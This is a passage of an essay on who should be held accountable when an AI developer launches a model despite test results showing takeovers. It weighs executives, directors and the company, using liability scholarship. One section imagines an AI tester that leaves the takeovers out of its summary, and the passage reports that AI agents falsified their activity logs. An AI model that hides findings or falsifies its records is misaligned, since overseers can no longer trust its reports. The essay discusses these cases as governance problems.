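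A review like theirs is fairer than judging by the outcome, because an executive can make a sensible decision and be unlucky. But a chief executive with a good lawyer could write a polished answer to every warning and launch anyway. The reviewers would have to decide whether the reasons were good, which is much harder than checking that they exist.

The directors on the committee could say that two pages told them almost nothing. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) discusses a recent Australian case, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier*, in which the court said that directors can't excuse themselves by pleading that they had too much to read. The committee's directors had too little, but the court also noted that boards can control what information they get. A committee that accepts two pages has partly chosen to know that little. The decision doesn't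 bind American courts, though the point seems just as true of an American board.

### If the safety officer had approved

If the safety officer had a veto, as Anthropic's appears to, and signed the approval with the chief executive, the officer would also answer for the release. An officer who had heard about the three takeovers from a tester and signed anyway might be more to blame than the chief executive, who in this version would have had no memo advising delay. If the officer had read only the one-page summary, the research lead would have misled them both, though the officer, as an expert, should have asked to see the results.

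The chief executive would be a little less responsible in this version, because launching is more reasonable when your own expert agrees. A second signature would not halve the chief executive's responsibility, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount that people divide. For the same reason, British banking rules normally make managers who share a duty each answer for all of it.

### If a committee had voted

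Suppose seven executives voted five to two for the launch. Each of the five can truthfully say that it would have gone ahead without their vote, because four were enough. Dennis Thompson rejects such an excuse because it would clear everyone who can use it, which here means all five. The two who voted against the launch don't answer for it, but they do answer for whether they told the others what they knew.

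If the chief executive called the vote and gave the members only the one-page summary, the chief executive should answer for that as well. Otherwise, an executive could avoid responsibility for any launch by having six colleagues vote on it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want each decision to have an identifiable owner whom others can later ask to explain it, so they would not accept "the committee" as an answer to who decided. A company could still hold a vote if it named one member as the owner. That member would also need a veto, because otherwise they could have to answer for a launch they had voted against.

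### If the warning had never gone up

Suppose the research lead left the three takeovers out of the summary and the safety officer never spoke to a tester, so nobody senior had any warning. The research lead's responsibility would grow the most, especially if the lead knew the result was important and hid it, as Joe Sullivan hid the breach at Uber. The testers would be responsible only if they saw the summary and said nothing, and their lack of independence would count in their favour.

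The chief executive would no longer have ignored a warning, but would still answer for running a company in which one person could hide a test result. That fault is serious if staff had complained about summaries for a year, and smaller if nothing similar had happened before. The safety officer would answer for a similar fault if the job included checking summaries against the full reports.

### If AI systems had done most of the testing

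Finally, suppose an AI system ran the tests and wrote the summary. It logged the three takeovers but left them out of the summary, and no person read the log. Because no person softened the findings, it might seem that nobody below the chief executive was responsible.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that designers may point to an agent's autonomy to escape blame. It quotes the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin, who argue that replacing a person with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care. On that view, the research lead should check the AI system's summary as carefully as a junior tester's. The lead would answer for how the tests were set up and how much of the output people checked.

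*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes treating a developer as knowing about any risk that its tool's logs had flagged. That would stop the company from pleading ignorance, but it wouldn't identify the person who should have read the log. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give every AI agent a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. They would also have a separate system record what the agent did, because OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs in July 2026.

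The directors would be in a weaker position too. Petrin points out that company law often protects directors who rely in good faith on experts, but not those who rely on AI tools. A chief executive couldn't avoid the problem by banning the use of AI in testing, since Petrin expects that failing to use it could become a breach of duty once it is common and clearly works better.

### The cheapest cost avoider

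The five criteria concern what each person did. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi was more interested in minimizing society's total losses from accidents and from preventing them. He proposed placing liability on the cheapest cost avoider, the party who can prevent harm at the least cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) developed this into a test for courts. A court would ask who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. It would not have to decide whether anyone should have prevented the accident.

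Among the individuals, the chief executive is the best candidate because they could find out what a delay would cost and order one. The research lead could have prevented the harm with one extra sentence, but didn't know the cost of a delay and had no power to order it.

The company is an even better candidate. It can hire more testers, change how staff report results and limit who can use the model, and these precautions will remain after the chief executive leaves. It can also spread the cost of accidents across its customers through its prices, which no employee can do.

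Courts have used this idea. Pardolesi and Tassone describe a 2003 case in Venice in which a girl fell against a glass wall during a school gym class and was badly hurt. The school fitted unbreakable glass only afterwards. The court placed the cost on the public authority that ran the school, reasoning that it was in the best position to control the risk and pay for precautions. The teacher supervising the class could hardly have replaced the wall.

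Most people who apply the idea to AI also compare companies or users, not employees. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, says judges used it to extend product liability to new risks, such as those from cars. A review on Jotwell quotes Sharkey as saying courts would ask whether the user or the developer is best placed to prevent harm. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic studies tend to identify the developer as best placed, because a model's operators can do less to prevent harm as it becomes more autonomous. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, similarly lists developers, distributors and deployers.

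The test can select individuals if we apply it to one precaution at a time. The research lead could most easily have reported the takeovers, the chief executive could most easily have arranged the six weeks, and the committee's chair could most easily have asked for the missing pages. Each therefore has a different duty, which is much closer to the table above than to naming a single culprit.

However, the test is a poor guide to blame. In *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, Coleman (2005) objects that Calabresi asked what society should do about accidents instead of whether one person should compensate another, and that he treated the costs of accidents as more important than whether anyone had done wrong. A chief executive who loses a career over an accident they couldn't reasonably have prevented has a much better complaint than a company that pays for one, because the company loses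 money and can raise its prices.

### The chief executive alone

The argument for holding only the chief executive responsible goes as follows:

1. The chief executive sets the launch date and controls the staff and money that a safer launch would need.
2. The chief executive usually gains more from the launch than other employees do.
3. When several people share the blame, each of them can point to the others.
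4. Therefore, the chief executive alone should answer for the release.

This would be simple to enforce and would make passing a decision to a subordinate pointless. But the research lead would face no outside penalty for misleading everyone. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against using their proposal this way. They want a name on each decision so that responsibility for it can't be lost in a committee, "not to hold one person responsible for a failure of the whole institution". They also worry that people with too much to lose will choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. A chief executive in that position might copy whatever rivals do.

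A supporter could reply that a chief executive who had suffered for the research lead's mistake would discipline the lead. That is plausible if the lead was careless, but much less so if the chief executive wanted a reassuring summary and the lead knew it.

### A designated safety executive

Someone who prefers to make a safety executive answer could argue:

1. Judging a dangerous capability takes expertise that most chief executives lack.
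2. An executive whose career depends on that judgement will look harder for problems.
3. A safety executive doesn't have to meet revenue targets, so their judgement is less biased.
4. Therefore, the safety executive should answer for the release.

In the invented case, this would punish the one executive who advised waiting. It seems right that the post should come with a veto, and that an officer with one would have stopped the launch. But a veto changes who decides as well as who answers. The chief executive would also still control the testing budget, for which a safety executive can't fairly answer.

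Another question is whether the power to stop a launch should belong to someone so senior. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a cord on Toyota's production lines that any worker can pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment. The testers knew more than the safety officer, and a right to pause the launch for a few days would have given them time to explain the takeovers.

### The directors

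1. Directors can overrule the chief executive and choose a new one.
2. Outside directors don't work for the chief executive and usually gain less from a launch.
3. A model could do more damage than its developer can pay for, so somebody besides the company should have something to lose.
4. Therefore, the directors should answer for the release.

The third premise is an old idea in the economics of liability. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, calls it a "gatekeeper strategy", in which the law extends liability to people such as outside directors and accountants when liability for the company isn't enough. Kraakman adds that gatekeepers are less useful against deliberate misconduct if they are easy to bypass. If only new models have to go to the safety committee, a chief executive could bypass it by calling the next model an update.

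The more practical objection is that directors work part-time. If they had to answer for every launch, they would have to repeat the managers' work, and good candidates might refuse the job. But directors can instead answer for the rules about what reaches them. The committee would have seen the memo if it had been required to see every objection from the safety officer, and such a rule would have taken almost no effort. Directors who had no such rule should explain why, even if they never voted on the launch.

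### Several people for distinct duties

1. Different people controlled the test report, the advice, the budget and the final decision.
2. People should answer for what they controlled and not for what they didn't.
3. A company can write down these duties before a launch.
4. Therefore, each person should answer for their own duty.

Choi supports the first premise, complaining that most approaches to AI safety focus on the technology and overlook the workers who design, test and maintain it.

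Everyone can perform their own duty and still leave a check undone. Suppose the research lead's page was a fair summary but too short to explain the doubt about the simulation, and nobody had the job of comparing it with the full report. Each person could then show that they did what their job description required, and nobody would answer for the missing check.

Combining this position with a named decision owner would solve much of the problem. The owner would answer for the whole decision, including any gaps between other people's duties, and the others would answer for their own parts. Under Rosenbacke and colleagues' scheme, a record made before the launch would list who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, and anyone who overrode a warning. The public would see only a summary, and an independent supervisor would keep the names of those who objected, so that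 junior staff could object safely.

This arrangement fits the invented case better than naming any one person, because the research lead and the chief executive did different things wrong. It is also the most complicated to run. It depends on a supervisor that no AI developer yet has, and on real consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a name without such consequences "decoration". At a small developer, one person might be research lead, safety officer and chief executive at once, and the distinctions between those roles would mean very little.

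### The company only

1. Harm from an AI model often results from many small acts, none of which is a serious wrong by itself.
2. A company can be at fault as a whole, even if no individual is.
3. A company can find and discipline the employees responsible better than a court can.
4. As AI systems make more of the decisions, managers will personally contribute less to them.
5. Therefore, the law should make the company pay and leave its staff to the company.

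Petrin's paper, published by the European Corporate Governance Institute, supports much of this. Some US courts have combined the acts or knowledge of several employees and attributed them to the company. Petrin thinks this suits AI better than searching for one person's mistake, and expects that in the long term managers' personal fault "will play a marginal role". Managers would become stewards who ensure the right systems and controls are in place. *In Defense of Corporate Criminal Liability* (2000) goes further on the second premise, arguing that a company has its own identity in the community and can deserve punishment separately from its managers.

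But a steward can still do a bad job. If the chief executive's main duty were to keep good systems in place, they would have to explain why a single page could replace a 40-page report. Petrin's prediction would therefore change what managers answer for more than it would excuse them. The prediction is also about the long term, and Petrin accepts that the law today still expects people to use their own judgement.

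The best objection to leaving individuals out comes from economics. In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) show that a company may be unable to make its employees careful enough, even if it has to pay for all the harm they cause. In their example, an accident that does $500,000 of harm has a 4% chance of happening if an employee is careless and a 1% chance if the employee is careful. Being careful takes the employee effort worth $2,000 but reduces the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000, so it is clearly worthwhile.

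Suppose the worst the company can do after an accident is refuse to pay the employee's wages, and that the employee needs to expect $30,000 on average to take the job. The table compares this case with one in which the state can also fine the employee $100,000.

| Penalty after an accident | Wage if there is no accident | Average income if careful, minus the cost of care | Average income if careless |
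|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of wages | $32,323 | $30,000 | $31,030 |
| Loss of wages and a $100,000 fine | $33,333 | $30,000 | $28,000 |

The fine makes it better for the employee to be careful, when they would otherwise do better by being careless. The company benefits too, even though it has to pay higher wages to make up for the risk of a fine. Its average cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because there are fewer accidents.

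Polinsky and Shavell assumed that even senior officers rarely had more than a few million dollars, which isn't true of the founders of large AI developers. But a company can't easily take a founder's fortune, and a disaster could cost far more than that. The problem is worse when people work in teams, because employees have even less to fear if they expect the company never to work out who was at fault.

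Making only the company pay can also undermine the third premise, that companies are good at finding out who was responsible. Kraakman summarises research showing that a company may look less hard for wrongdoing if what it finds could be used against it. Hamdani and Klement similarly argue that very harsh firm-wide penalties might discourage monitoring within professional firms, such as accounting firms.

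A defender of the company-only view can reply that courts make mistakes about individuals. Careful employees who fear being wrongly found careless may take too many precautions or avoid useful work. Polinsky and Shavell accept that this weakens the case for punishing employees. They propose making the company pay for all the harm it causes, but penalising employees only if they were careless. In the invented case, the company would compensate the people who drank the water even if all its staff had been careful, and the chief executive would face a penalty only if launching without answering the memo was careless.
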